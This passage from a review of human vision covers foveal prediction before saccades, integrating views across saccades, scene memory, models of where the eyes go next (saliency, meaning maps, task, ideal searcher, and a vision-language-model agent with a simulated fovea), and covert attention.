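The advantage is small. Kroell and Rolfs's follow-up study of nine people, *The magnitude and time course of pre-saccadic foveal prediction* (2025), varied how clearly the target stood out. When the central patch's tilt matched the target's, detection of the patch rose by about 3 percentage points with the two faintest targets and by 5 to 7 points with the two clearest. When there was no central patch, people who reported one anyway tended to report the target's tilt.

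The most direct evidence comes from Kämmer, Kroell and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback of peripheral saccade targets to early foveal cortex*. They scanned 28 people who made saccades to a picture that vanished before their eyes reached it. In the trials they analysed, the picture never entered the central 2 degrees of vision. The four pictures formed two pairs with similar outlines, a horn with a tiger and a guitar with a kangaroo. A classifier given activity from the central part of V1 was right 57.4% of the time about which of two pictures a person had been about to look at, where guessing would give 50%. When people saw the pictures directly at the fovea, it was right 84.1% of the time.

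A classifier trained on activity evoked by the vanishing pictures also worked on pictures that people saw directly, with 57.2% correct, so the two kinds of activity must be partly alike. Accuracy fell when the two pictures shared a shape, but not when they shared a category, so the feedback seems to carry something like the object's outline rather than its category. Accuracy also dipped between the peripheral part of V1 and the fovea, then rose again at the centre. This counts against the simpler explanation that activity spilled over from the peripheral part, because accuracy should then have declined steadily towards the fovea.

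Brain imaging is too slow to show whether this activity came before or after the saccade, and Kämmer and colleagues could not fully exclude mental imagery. It is also unclear whether the effect is limited to saccade targets. *The Representation of Stimulus Features during Stable Fixation and Active Vision* (2025) describes a similar effect for peripheral striped patterns that people were not about to look at. Before the eyes moved, the coarseness of the stripes could be read from brain signals for locations around the point of gaze.

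Information also spreads the other way, from the fovea outwards. In the uniformity illusion, people stare at the middle of a pattern that has circles in the centre and other shapes around them. After a few seconds, the whole pattern seems to consist of circles. The brain still registers what is really in the periphery. When the illusion makes peripheral lines seem to change their tilt, the aftereffect that normally follows a tilted pattern matches the real lines, not the ones people see. This spreading may help explain why people rarely notice how poor their peripheral vision is, but it has limits. In the Hermann grid, a lattice of white bands on black, dark spots appear at every crossing except the one a person is looking at, and the clear crossing at the fovea does not remove them.

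### Learning which views belong together

The same object can look different in size, shape or sharpness in the periphery and at the fovea. The nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that people learn from experience which peripheral impression goes with which foveal one. Experimenters can test this by using a computer to alter an object during a saccade, which gives viewers misleading experience. Most viewers do not notice the change.

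In 2005, David Cox and colleagues swapped one greeble for another while people's eyes were moving toward it. Greebles are invented objects that people have to learn to tell apart. After as few as 120 swaps, people were less likely to report a difference between the greeble they had seen in the periphery and the one their eyes landed on. In later experiments, a square turned into a circle during the saccade, and people began to see the peripheral square as rounder.

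Those tests compared an object at the fovea with the memory of one seen before the saccade, so the training might have changed only the memory. In 2016, Matteo Valsecchi and Karl Gegenfurtner avoided this problem by showing a central and a peripheral shape together and asking people to compare their sizes before each saccade. If the peripheral shape always grew during the saccade, people came to see it as larger before the saccade. Training on one side of the visual field also changed judgements at the mirror-image position on the other side.

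People might still be adjusting their answers rather than seeing differently. One piece of evidence against this is that people who notice the trick change their judgements as much as those who don't. Stewart and colleagues point out that this comparison is not decisive, because people who notice may also have more precise expectations, which would lead them to learn more from the mismatch.

Recalibration also happens when the object stays the same. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a disc surrounded by large discs looks smaller than it is. The effect reverses in the periphery, where the disc looks larger. This reversal disappeared after people had looked at the display repeatedly.

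### Combining the two views

The simplest way the brain could use one view to improve the next is fusion, laying one image over the other like two transparencies. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* (2026) describes a famous test of this by John Jonides, David Irwin and Steven Yantis. They showed 12 dots before a saccade and another 12 after it. Together the dots filled all but one position in a five-by-five grid, and participants had to say which position was empty. Participants did well, but the screen's phosphor kept glowing after the first dots should have disappeared, so the two sets overlapped on the screen itself. Later experiments without this fault found no fusion. More recent work has produced it only when the second pattern was faint and the task did not depend on exact alignment.

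The brain could instead extract a property from each view, such as tilt or colour, and average the two values. A sensible average gives more weight to the more reliable view. If $s_p$ and $s_f$ are the peripheral and foveal estimates of a tilt, and $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_f$ are their typical errors (standard deviations), the best combined estimate is

$$\hat{s} = w_p s_p + (1-w_p)s_f, \qquad w_p = \frac{1/\sigma_p^2}{1/\sigma_p^2 + 1/\sigma_f^2}$$

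provided the errors are independent. Wolf and Schütz tested this with 14 people who looked at a striped pattern 15 degrees away and judged whether it leaned clockwise or anticlockwise. When people saw it only in the periphery, their typical error was 2.1 degrees of tilt. When they saw it only at the fovea, it was 1.1 degrees. The reliabilities are then 1/2.1² = 0.23 and 1/1.1² = 0.83, and the peripheral view should get a weight of 0.23/(0.23 + 0.83), or about 0.22.

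To measure the actual weight, the researchers rotated the pattern by 2.5 degrees during the saccade. If people ignored the peripheral view, the rotation would not affect their judgement. With a weight of 0.22, it should shift the tilt they perceived by about half a degree. The observed weight was 0.24. Wolf and Schütz also reduced the contrast of the foveal pattern, which made the foveal view less reliable:

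| Contrast at the fovea | Typical foveal error | Peripheral weight predicted from average errors | Peripheral weight observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.1° | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Medium | 2.8° | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Low | 7.4° | 0.93 | 0.83 |

People relied more on peripheral vision as foveal vision got worse, though perhaps not quite as much as they should have. The differences from the predicted weights were not statistically significant.

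These weights don't prove that anyone combined the views. A person who relied on the peripheral view in 24% of trials and the foveal view in the rest would produce the same average. Real combination should also reduce uncertainty, because the reliabilities add up:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_p^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma_f^2}$$

With errors of 2.1 and 1.1 degrees, the combined error would be 0.97 degrees, only slightly better than the fovea alone. The gain is largest when the two views are equally good. Two errors of 2 degrees would combine to 1.4. An observer who switched between the views instead of combining them could never do better than the better view alone.

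In a second experiment, Wolf and Schütz left the tilt unchanged during the saccade. At high contrast, the typical error was 2.07 degrees with the foveal view alone and 1.41 degrees with both views. Eleven of 13 people did better with both views than with either alone. This condition was the closest to ordinary vision, and the improvement barely reached statistical significance.

In *Near-optimal integration of orientation information across saccades* (2015), Ganmor, Landy and Simoncelli made the gain easier to detect by adjusting the contrasts until each person judged tilt about equally well with the foveal or the peripheral view. Almost all of the ten participants did better with both views, though slightly worse than the formula predicts. Participants gave the foveal view too much weight, even when they saw the pattern at the fovea first and then looked away from it, so a tendency to favour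 the most recent view could not explain the error.

Seeing the pattern for longer does not seem to explain why two views help. Ganmor and colleagues found no significant benefit when they imitated the sequence by moving the pattern from the periphery to the fovea while the eyes stayed still. They suggest that people treat the two views as one object after a saccade, but as separate objects when the pattern jumps by itself. Emma Stewart and Alexander Schütz also found that the benefit did not match what doubling the viewing time of a single view should produce.

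People can combine views in this way without fusing the images. In *Numerosity estimation benefits from transsaccadic information integration* (2017), people estimated the number of dots in a cloud that they saw before and after a saccade. They benefited from both views even when the dots changed position or switched from black to white. If the brain had laid the images over each other, black and white dots in the same place would have cancelled to grey and people would have reported fewer dots, but they didn't. The brain evidently carried an estimate of number across the saccade, without a copy of the dots.

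This process, transsaccadic integration, is also fragile. Stewart and Schütz found that it suffered when people had to remember even one other item during the saccade. A distracting coloured object had a similar effect. Stewart and colleagues therefore doubt that integration makes the whole visual world seem stable. They suggest it happens mainly when someone picks out an object in the periphery and looks at it to examine it more closely. The laboratory tasks all resembled that situation, because people saw a single pattern that they knew they would have to judge.

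### Remembering the rest of the scene

A person looking at a kitchen makes dozens of fixations, but this kind of integration covers one object at a time. In the 1990s, experiments on change blindness, the failure to notice large changes in a scene, suggested that people carry very little else from one fixation to the next. John Grimes altered photographs during saccades while people studied them for a memory test. In one picture he swapped two men's heads, and half the viewers missed it. Ronald Rensink and colleagues got similar results using a brief blank instead of a saccade. They alternated the original and altered pictures with the blank in between, and people often needed many repetitions to find the difference.

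The psychologist Kevin O'Regan argued in 1992 that people have little need for a detailed internal picture, because the world can serve as an "outside memory". Someone who wants to know the colour of a mug can look at it again. Dana Ballard, Mary Hayhoe and Jeff Pelz found people relying on the world in a similar way when they copied a pattern of coloured blocks. People often looked at the pattern twice for each block, apparently once for its colour and once for its position, although remembering both would have saved a saccade.

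Change blindness is weaker evidence for this account than it seems. To notice a change, a person has to retain the old view and enough of the new one, then compare them, and the comparison could be what fails. Wolf and Schütz add that integration could itself cause the failure, because someone who has merged two views may no longer have access to each separately. Ganmor and colleagues' participants did not notice when the pattern rotated during the saccade, yet the earlier tilt still influenced their answers.

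A 1996 experiment by Heiner Deubel and colleagues provides further evidence that people retain information from the previous fixation. People are poor at noticing that an object has shifted during a saccade. But when the researchers briefly removed the object as the eyes landed and then showed it in its new position, people detected the shift much better. The blank adds no information about where the object used to be, so people must have retained its old position across the saccade.

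Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson tested memory for objects more directly in 2002. They tracked people's eyes as they viewed pictures of scenes, and changed an object only after a person had looked at it and then looked away. A notebook might be rotated or replaced with a different notebook. People detected these changes more often than chance, sometimes only when their eyes returned to the object. They also did well when they later had to choose between the original object and an altered one. In a 2004 experiment by Hollingworth, people followed a dot from object to object. They remembered the last two objects best. Memory for earlier objects was worse but still well above chance. It did not decline further after ten more objects, and declined only modestly after 402.

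Defenders of the outside-memory view can reply that choosing between two notebooks requires remembering much less than a picture of the desk. A person might remember only that the notebook had a spiral binding. These experiments also tested objects that people had looked at directly, and most of a scene never comes near the centre of gaze. The copying task instead shows how much people choose to remember when they can easily look again. The evidence rules out the strong claim that visual information disappears once attention moves on. It is consistent with a scene memory made up of fairly detailed records of objects, with gaps that people fill by looking again.

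### A model with every token available

A vision-language model that takes in an image once has no such gaps to fill, because its visual tokens remain available throughout the answer. If asked whether two mugs at opposite ends of a shelf match, it has the tokens for both mugs available at once. It can still answer incorrectly, but for different reasons than in change blindness. The encoder may have lost the detail that distinguishes the mugs, or the language model may fail to use it.

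Because the model keeps the same tokens, returning to them gives it no new evidence. The formula for combining two views assumes that their errors are independent. Two equally good looks can therefore reduce an error of 2 degrees to 1.4, but reading one measurement twice leaves the error at 2. A model that attends to the same visual token at a hundred successive steps may make better use of what the token contains, but it gets no second measurement of the mug. A second measurement requires a new encoding of the image, such as an enlarged crop. A model with limited room for earlier crops then has to carry some information from one crop to the next, as people do between fixations.

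## What decides where the eyes go next

People typically make two or three fixations a second, and they have to choose each new target from the coarse, crowded view in their periphery. Researchers disagree about what determines the choice. The eyes might go to whatever stands out from its surroundings, whatever means something to the viewer, whatever the current task calls for, or wherever looking should provide the most new information. These accounts are hard to test against each other because they often predict the same target. For example, a face on an empty beach stands out, means something to the viewer, matters for most tasks and reveals a lot about what is happening.

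### Saliency

Saliency is how much a place in a picture stands out by contrast, colour or orientation, regardless of what the viewer is trying to do. In 1998 Laurent Itti, Christof Koch and Ernst Niebur published a program that compares each point in a picture with its surroundings in brightness, colour and edge orientation, at several scales, and combines the differences into a single saliency map. The theory is that the highest peak on the map attracts the eyes. To predict a sequence of fixations, researchers start at that peak, block out the area around it and move to the next highest. A later program, Graph-Based Visual Saliency (GBVS), builds its map from similar features.

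People also use "saliency map" more loosely to mean any heat map of fixations, according to *Vision toolkit part 3. Scanpaths and derived representations for gaze behavior characterization*. In computer vision, a "saliency model" can be any program that predicts gaze, including one trained on human eye movements.

Henderson, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *Meaning and Attentional Guidance in Scenes*, reject the theory but grant that the visual system does compute features of this kind and that a program can produce the map for any picture without human help. Many experiments have also found that saliency maps correlate with where people look. But in ordinary photographs the places with strong contrast tend to be objects, and people may look at objects because of what they are.

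### Meaning

To separate the two explanations, *Meaning-based guidance of attention in scenes as revealed by meaning maps* (Henderson and Hayes, 2017) used a map of meaning in the same format as a saliency map. Henderson and Hayes cut photographs into overlapping circular patches of two sizes and had online workers rate how informative or recognisable each patch was. The workers saw each patch without the rest of the scene. Henderson and Hayes then averaged and smoothed the ratings to make the meaning map.

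The two kinds of map turned out to be very alike, with a correlation of about 0.8. They therefore shared 0.8² = 64% of their variance, and a map of either could predict gaze merely by resembling the other. Henderson and Hayes dealt with this by using a semi-partial correlation, which relates fixations to the part of one map that the other cannot predict:

$$sr_M = \frac{r_{FM} - r_{FS}\,r_{MS}}{\sqrt{1 - r_{MS}^2}}$$

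Here $r_{FM}$ is the correlation of fixations with meaning, $r_{FS}$ their correlation with saliency, and $r_{MS}$ the correlation between the two maps. *Meaning maps and saliency models based on deep convolutional neural networks* (Pedziwiatr, Kümmerer and colleagues, 2021) later found median correlations with fixations of 0.77 for meaning maps and 0.62 for the saliency model GBVS. With those values and an $r_{MS}$ of 0.8, meaning keeps a semi-partial correlation of (0.77 − 0.62 × 0.8)/0.6 = 0.46. Swapping the roles leaves saliency with 0.01, so a map can correlate well with fixations and still add almost nothing to what the other map predicts. These figures mix two sets of photographs, so they only illustrate the method.

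Henderson and Hayes found the same pattern. Both meaning and saliency maps predicted where people looked during 12 seconds of viewing, but only meaning made an independent contribution. Henderson and colleagues then got the same result when viewers described scenes aloud, and even when viewers counted bright patches, a task that should have favoured saliency.

Pedziwiatr and colleagues doubted that the ratings measured meaning. They compared meaning maps with DeepGaze II, a neural network that predicts fixations. One part extracts features that an earlier network had learned for recognising objects, and a second part learns from human eye movements how to combine those features into a map of likely fixations. With 20 viewers and 36 photographs, DeepGaze II's median correlation with human fixations was 0.83, against 0.77 for meaning maps. Training on gaze alone could not explain this advantage,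 because a model with the same second part but only simple features, such as local contrast, reached 0.68.

The other test changed the meaning of part of a picture. Each scene had a second version in which one object was out of place, such as a shoe instead of a hairbrush on a bathroom sink. People looked more at the out-of-place objects, but neither the meaning maps nor DeepGaze II gave those parts of the pictures more weight.

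One defence of the maps is that raters who see only isolated patches cannot know that a shoe is lying on a sink. Henderson and colleagues had called their maps "context-free" and suggested collecting ratings with the whole scene in view. *Semantic object-scene inconsistencies affect eye movements* reports that this did not solve the problem. Raters who could see the scene judged out-of-place objects *less* meaningful than ordinary ones, even though people look at out-of-place objects more.

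Henderson and colleagues also object to treating DeepGaze as a rival theory. People do not learn where to look by studying records of other people's fixations, so a network trained that way can predict gaze without explaining it. That objection seems right. DeepGaze is also not a clean example of "features without meaning", since *Deep saliency models learn low-, mid-, and high-level features* found that its predictions track both meaning ratings and simple saliency. Pedziwiatr, Kümmerer and colleagues (2021), who criticize meaning maps in *There is no evidence that meaning maps capture semantic information*, agree that meaning guides the eyes but dispute that the maps measure it. The shoe on the sink is good evidence for both of their points. It also suggests that the eyes may be drawn more by a question the viewer wants to resolve than by a quantity stored in each patch.

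### The task

The classic evidence that goals direct the eyes comes from the Russian psychologist Alfred Yarbus, who in the 1960s recorded people's eye movements as they looked at the painting *An Unexpected Visitor*. *The intersection between the oculomotor and hippocampal memory systems* reports that viewers looked at the furnishings and wall hangings when asked about the family's wealth, and at the faces when asked about the people's ages. Saliency cannot explain the difference, because the painting was the same for both questions.

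Yarbus's evidence was thin, though. *Advancing eye movement analysis through compositional modeling* points out that a single participant did all seven tasks, in a fixed order, with three minutes for each. Researchers later repeated the experiment with 17 observers, and another team repeated it using webcams and got usable data from 26 people. The webcam version reproduced key features of the original despite the webcams' poor accuracy.

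A stricter test is to infer the task from the eye movements. In 2012 Michelle Greene and colleagues tried this with people who viewed photographs for 10 seconds each. Their classifier could identify the picture and the viewer better than chance, but not which of four tasks the viewer had been doing. *Predicting an observer's task using multi-fixation pattern analysis* reanalysed the same data with stronger algorithms and could predict the task. Borji and Itti (2014), in *Defending Yarbus*, also found that eye movements reveal the task. The 2012 failure therefore came at least partly from the method, but it still suggests that the task is harder to infer than Yarbus's drawings make it seem.

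Even a good model predicts gaze better in some tasks than in others. *Task-dependence in scene perception* measured how much better DeepGaze 2 predicts fixations than a map that gives every place the same probability. The gain was about 0.7 bits per fixation when people guessed which country a photograph showed, and about 0.4 bits when they counted the people in it. This means the model typically gave the fixated place about 1.6 (2^0.7) times the map's probability in the first task and 1.3 (2^0.4) times in the second.

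The task account doesn't explain where people look when nobody has given them a task, and a researcher can always invent a task afterwards to fit where they looked. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2025), in *Eye movements during free viewing to maximize scene understanding*, proposed that people try by default to work out what is happening in the scene, and tested this. They made 18 pairs of photographs in which a small change altered the story but barely altered the saliency or meaning maps. Groups of 50 people viewed the photographs for two seconds each, either freely or in order to describe the scene, count objects or find an object. With fixations on people excluded, the free viewers' fixation maps correlated at 0.54 with those of the describers, 0.42 with those of the counters and 0.32 with those of the searchers.

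Murlidaran and Eckstein also measured how much each object mattered by erasing it and seeing how much people's descriptions of the scene changed. In free viewing, people looked at the object that mattered most more often than at the peak of the GBVS map, the meaning map or the DeepGaze map. When 30 other people had to keep their eyes still for half a second, those looking at a critical object described the scene better than those looking at an irrelevant one, so fixating critical objects helps understanding.

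The advantage disappeared when the researchers compared whole maps of fixations, where their measure did about as well as DeepGaze and meaning maps. The theory also fits the start of viewing less well. In pictures where the critical object differed from the things people in the scene seemed to be looking at or grasping, the first two fixations went more often to those things. The critical object drew more fixations only from the sixth fixation on. All the photographs contained a person or part of one, usually in the middle of some action, whereas a forest or an empty kitchen may have no critical object.

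### The ideal searcher

If the eyes move to learn something, it should be possible to calculate the best place to look. In *Optimal eye movement strategies in visual search*, Najemnik and Geisler (2005) did this for the simple task of finding a small striped patch hidden at one of 85 places in a disc of visual noise 15 degrees across. Their ideal searcher is an algorithm with perfect memory and eyesight matched to a particular person's.

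They first measured that eyesight by having the person look at the centre of the screen while the patch appeared at known places. The person's accuracy at each place gave the patch's visibility there, $d'$. A $d'$ of zero means the person can only guess, and larger values mean more reliable detection. As expected, visibility fell with eccentricity.

During a search, each fixation gives the algorithm a noisy response $W$ from every possible place. Its average is +0.5 where the patch is and −0.5 elsewhere, and its random error has a standard deviation of $1/d'$, so responses from far out are unreliable. After $T$ fixations, the probability that the patch is at place $i$ is

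$$p_i(T) = \frac{\text{prior}(i)\,\exp\!\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} d'^{\,2}_{ik(t)}\,W_{ik(t)}\right)}{\sum_j \text{prior}(j)\,\exp\!\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} d'^{\,2}_{jk(t)}\,W_{jk(t)}\right)}$$

where $k(t)$ is the point of gaze at fixation $t$. If one probability is high enough, the search ends. Otherwise the algorithm considers every possible next fixation $k$ and takes the one with the best chance of a correct answer afterwards:

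$$k(T+1) = \arg\max_k \sum_i p_i(T)\,P(\text{correct} \mid i, k)$$

A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. The target is equally likely to be at A, B or C, which lie in a row 4 degrees apart. Visibility is 3 at the point of gaze, 2.5 at 2 degrees, 1.5 at 4 degrees and 0.5 at 8 degrees. The searcher starts by looking at A:

| Place | Distance from gaze | $d'$ | Response $W$ | $\exp(d'^2 W)$ | New probability |
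|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 3 | −0.4 | 0.03 | 1% |
| B | 4° | 1.5 | +0.2 | 1.57 | 60% |
| C | 8° | 0.5 | +0.1 | 1.03 | 39% |

One fixation has almost ruled out A. In practice only B and C remain, so the chance of a correct answer after the next fixation depends on their combined visibility, $d'^2_B + d'^2_C$. Looking straight at B gives 3² + 1.5² = 11.25. Looking at C gives the same total, although C is less likely to hold the target, because finding nothing at C is as informative as finding the target at B. Looking midway between them gives 2.5² + 2.5² = 12.5, so the midpoint is the best choice even though the target cannot be there. It gives a 96.3% chance of a correct answer, compared with 95.5% for looking at B or C.

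If B and C were 8 degrees apart, looking at the midpoint would give 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5, while looking directly at either place would give 9.25. With the same probabilities for B and C, the chance of a correct answer would be 86% from the midpoint and 94% from a direct look. As the gap widens, the best strategy changes from looking at the midpoint to looking directly at B or C.

In Najemnik and Geisler's simulations, the ideal searcher sometimes looks between likely places and sometimes makes a long jump to rule out an unlikely one. It rarely returns to a place it has just checked. The two human observers, who were the researchers themselves, needed nearly as few fixations as the ideal searcher. They did far better than a searcher that used the same probabilities but looked at random places. Typical saccades were about 3 degrees long for both the people and the ideal searcher, compared with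 7 degrees for the random searcher.

People's memory across fixations is far from perfect, but the task requires little memory. In the simulations, information from more than one or two fixations back hardly helped, except for a rough record of where the eyes had already been.

However, a simpler searcher that always looks at the place most likely to contain the target needs only 0.5 to 2 more fixations than the ideal searcher. Najemnik and Geisler argue that people do not follow this simpler rule, because their fixations form a ring about 5 degrees from the centre of the display, like the ideal searcher's but unlike the simpler searcher's. This is fairly weak evidence that people weigh up every possible fixation.

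In *Human Visual Search Does Not Maximize the Post-Saccadic Probability of Identifying Targets*, Morvan and Maloney (2012) tested whether people change strategy when the best strategy changes abruptly. They used displays of three items and varied the items' spacing in one experiment and their size in another, so that the best strategy changed at a critical value. None of their observers changed strategy.

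People could also search well without calculating where to look next. *Inefficient Eye Movements* describes a model by Alasdair Clarke and colleagues that draws each saccade at random from a set of recorded human saccades. Najemnik and Geisler's evidence against random search doesn't rule out this model, because their random searcher jumped anywhere in the display, whereas recorded saccades already have human lengths and directions. *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* adds that search strategies differ greatly from person to person, which is hard to reconcile with everyone approaching a single optimum.

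Some of the shortfall may be sensible. *Human visual search follows a suboptimal Bayesian strategy* notes that the ideal models assume unlimited memory and ignore the drawbacks of moving the eyes, such as the poorer accuracy of long saccades. Planning also takes time. In *Efficient saccade planning requires time*, Verghese (2025) found that people took longer to start their saccades in the conditions where those saccades were more informative.

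How long a fixation lasts depends on planning, but also on the image features at the point of gaze and what the person is thinking about the image. The task affects the duration of fixations less than their location. *The Changing Landscape* describes an experiment in which changing the task changed where people fixated but not for how long. Cronin and colleagues found no difference in average fixation duration between memorising photographs and judging their beauty, although the tasks differed in the spread of durations and in how eye movements changed over the trial.

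### An agent trained to understand scenes

The ideal searcher requires an exact description of its target and the statistics of the background, which nobody can write down for a street or a dinner party. In May 2026, Murlidaran and colleagues avoided this problem by having a program learn where to look through trial and error. They gave a VLM, Ovis2.5, a fovea and trained a small network to move it so that the VLM would describe scenes well. The network's training included no human eye movements. If it still moved the fovea to where people look, that would suggest that a fovea and the goal of understanding a scene can together produce the human pattern.

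At $\theta$ degrees from the fixated point, the team's blur left a resolution of

$$R(\theta) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \theta}$$

so a smaller $\alpha$ gives a steeper loss. To choose $\alpha$, they had 20 people describe 277 images after only two or four fixations. They then gave the VLM the same fixations on a subset of 124 images, which it could describe as well as people when nothing was blurred, and adjusted the blur until its descriptions were as accurate as the people's. The result was $\alpha = 0.63$. At 10 degrees this leaves 0.63/10.63, or about a seventeenth, of the central resolution. The cortical magnification formula implies a loss of less than fourfold at that distance, so the blur is much stronger than acuity alone would justify. Perhaps it had to make up for the crowding that it leaves out.

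From a blurred view, the network chose the next fixation on a grid of 20 by 20 cells, each 1.4 degrees wide. The VLM then described the updated image, and a language model scored how similar the description was to one of the fully sharp image. If $S_j$ is the similarity after fixation $j$, the reward was

$$\text{reward}_j = S_j - \max_{k<j} S_k$$

rescaled, with negative values set to zero. A fixation earned something only if it took the description beyond the best so far. Training used 24,000 images, which the team selected because a view from the corner gave a poor idea of what was happening.

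For the test, 50 other people freely viewed 147 new images for two seconds each. The researchers had chosen images whose most salient spot was away from whatever mattered most to the scene. Both the viewers and the agent started about 10 degrees below the centre, and the researchers compared their next four fixations. Both looked first towards the centre and favoured people, text, things that someone was holding or looking at, and objects whose removal changed the description of the scene. The agent's preference for that last group is partly built in, since the researchers also used an AI model's descriptions to identify the important objects, so the independent finding is that human viewers shared this preference.

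Both the goal and the amount of blur affected where the agents looked. The team trained two more agents with the same blur, one to describe the smallest man-made object in view and the other to classify the scene. Both looked less at people, text and important objects than the original agent did, and matched human viewers less well. So did agents trained to describe scenes with much stronger blur ($\alpha = 0.2$) or hardly any ($\alpha = 20$). With weak blur, the tendency to look at the centre first also weakened. Researchers often attribute that tendency to photographers placing their subjects in the middle. The agent's behaviour suggests that the centre is also a good place for a viewer with a fovea to look first, because it brings every part of the picture as close as possible to the point of gaze.

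People learning to look at the world have no perfect description to compare with their own, so Murlidaran and colleagues also trained a version of their agent that was rewarded for reducing the VLM's uncertainty. At each step in writing a description, the VLM assigns a probability $p_k$ to every possible next token. The uncertainty is the entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, averaged over the tokens of ten candidate descriptions. This version matched the frequency of human fixations on each category slightly better than the original. It is also the closest of their agents to the idea of expected information gain, although a model can become more certain of a description that is wrong.

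The team also tested the original agent, without retraining, on published data from 6,720 people aged 5 to 72 who had viewed 40 other images. The agent reproduced the relative frequency of fixations on people, touched objects and text, and matched the adults better than the alternatives did.

All of these comparisons count how often fixations fall on each kind of thing. On that measure the agent beat even DeepGaze, which looked at people, text and important objects more than viewers did. Murlidaran and colleagues suggest that DeepGaze was at a disadvantage because its training data came from several seconds of viewing, and the test covered only four fixations. When they compared maps of the exact places, DeepGaze won:

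| Model | Area under the curve | Correlation with human map |
|---|---|---|
| DeepGaze | 0.931 | 0.628 |
| Agent trained to describe scenes | 0.905 | 0.372 |
| Agent trained to classify scenes | 0.871 | 0.279 |
| GBVS | 0.845 | 0.238 |
| Agent trained to find the smallest object | 0.809 | 0.183 |
| Itti and Koch's saliency map | 0.533 | 0.060 |

The area under the curve is the chance that a model ranks a fixated place above one that nobody fixated, so guessing scores 0.5. The gap in correlation between DeepGaze and the agent is large. The agent is good at predicting what kind of thing people look at, but considerably worse at predicting the exact location.

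The agent also looked at people too rarely, and it tended to look at their bodies, whereas human viewers prefer faces. Asking the VLM to report each person's identity, feelings and gender as well as the events raised fixations on people to about the human level, but there were still too few on faces. When people look around, they may be doing more than working out what is happening. The difference could also come from the VLM's weaker grasp of faces or from the lack of crowding in the agent's periphery, since crowding may give people an extra reason to look directly at faces.

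The agent is even less like a human in how it handles past fixations. The program set the sharpness of each point in the image by its distance to the nearest current or past fixation, so every place the agent had visited stayed sharp. After four moves, the agent could see five regions clearly at once, including the one it started with, and had nothing to gain from looking back at any of them.

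## Attention without moving the eyes

An eye tracker records where the fovea points, but a person can concentrate on something else. A guest at a party may keep looking at the person talking to them while attending to the door in case a friend arrives. Covert attention means processing one place or feature preferentially without moving the eyes to it. *Neural Systems Control of Spatial Orienting*, by Posner, Cohen and Rafal, contrasts it with overt orienting, such as turning the eyes or the body. Researchers cannot observe covert attention directly, so they infer it when people detect things faster or more accurately at one place than at others.

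### Cueing experiments

In experiments by the psychologist Posner (1980) and two colleagues, people looked at the centre of a display, where an arrow pointed left or right. About a second later, a light appeared on one side, and they pressed a key as soon as it did. The light appeared on the side the arrow pointed to 80% of the time. On other trials, a plus sign replaced the arrow and indicated neither side. The researchers monitored people's eyes to make sure they stayed still. Responses in experiments of this kind take about a quarter of a second. Compared with the plus sign, a correct arrow typically speeds them up by 20 to 30 milliseconds, and a misleading one slows them by about 40.

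A flash in the periphery can also act as a cue. Posner and colleagues used a flash on one side to signal that the target would probably appear on the opposite side. For about the first 200 milliseconds, people still responded faster on the side of the flash. After that, they responded faster on the side where they expected the target. The flash apparently drew their attention involuntarily, and they then moved it deliberately. *Reflexive and Voluntary Orienting of Visual Attention* (Muller and Rabbitt, 1989) reports that brightening one of four boxes also took effect faster than a central arrow, but the effect faded sooner. Some of the difference in speed may be the time it takes to interpret an arrow.

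A cue could help people find a target without making them see any better. Suppose someone is looking for a faint target at eight places, and visual noise gives each empty place a 5% chance of looking like the target. The chance of at least one false alarm when there is no target is $1 - 0.95^8$, or 34%. If a cue narrows the search to two places, the chance falls to $1 - 0.95^2$, or about 10%, although every place looks the same as before. Rosenholtz's *Visual Attention in Crisis* cites a 1993 analysis by John Palmer and colleagues, who found that this kind of reasoning could fully explain their results with cued searches.

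*Visual attention* (Carrasco, 2011) reviews 25 years of research on covert attention, including its effects on contrast sensitivity and spatial resolution. Some effects of cues can't be explained by people making better use of the same visual information. In a 1998 experiment by Yaffa Yeshurun and Marisa Carrasco, people had to detect a patch of texture whose lines tilted differently from the background. People normally do this best a few degrees away from the point of gaze, apparently because foveal vision is too fine for the coarse pattern. A cue to the patch's location helped people farther out but made them worse near the centre. Better use of the same information should never make people worse, so the cue must have changed the information itself, probably by sharpening resolution.

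### Attention before a saccade

People usually move their eyes to whatever has caught their attention. In 1995, James Hoffman and Baskaran Subramaniam tested whether people could attend to one place while preparing to look at another. In their first experiment, people prepared a saccade to one of several places, and a letter they had to identify appeared briefly just before their eyes moved. They identified it best when it appeared where they were about to look. In a second experiment, the researchers told people to attend to one place while preparing a saccade to another. People still did best at the saccade's target, wherever they had tried to attend.

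Heiner Deubel and Werner Schneider found in 1996 that this advantage could be very narrow. Their participants made saccades to a particular character in a row, and just before the eyes moved, one of the characters briefly became either an E or its mirror image. People could tell which it was when it appeared at the saccade's target, but did little better than guessing when it appeared one character away. Knowing in advance where the letter would appear did not help them if they were about to look at its neighbour, so the advantage cannot be explained merely by people expecting the letter at the saccade's target.

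These results fit the premotor theory, which Giacomo Rizzolatti and colleagues proposed in 1987. It holds that covert attention is a saccade the brain has planned but not carried out. The strongest support comes from a 2001 experiment in which Tirin Moore and Mazyar Fallah stimulated monkeys' frontal eye field, a part of the cortex that helps control saccades. A current too weak to move the eyes still helped the monkeys detect a change at the place where a stronger current would have sent their gaze. Robert Rafal and colleagues also found that covert attention shifted more slowly in people with progressive supranuclear palsy, a brain disease that impairs eye movements.

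Other experiments separated attention from saccade planning. Raymond Klein reported in 1980 that preparing a saccade to a place did not make people faster at detecting a light there, and attending to a place did not make saccades to it start sooner. In 2005, Kirk Thompson and colleagues recorded from the frontal eye field while monkeys attended covertly. Cells that respond to visual stimuli became more active, but cells that trigger saccades did not. Daniel Smith and colleagues studied a woman who had been unable to move her eyes since birth. Flashes in the periphery did not attract her attention in the usual way, but she could shift her attention normally in the direction of a central arrow.

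The evidence suggests that people can't easily make a saccade without attending to its target, but that they can attend to a place without planning to look there. The premotor theory may explain how a flash involuntarily draws attention, but it probably doesn't explain all covert attention.

### Looking without noticing, and noticing without looking

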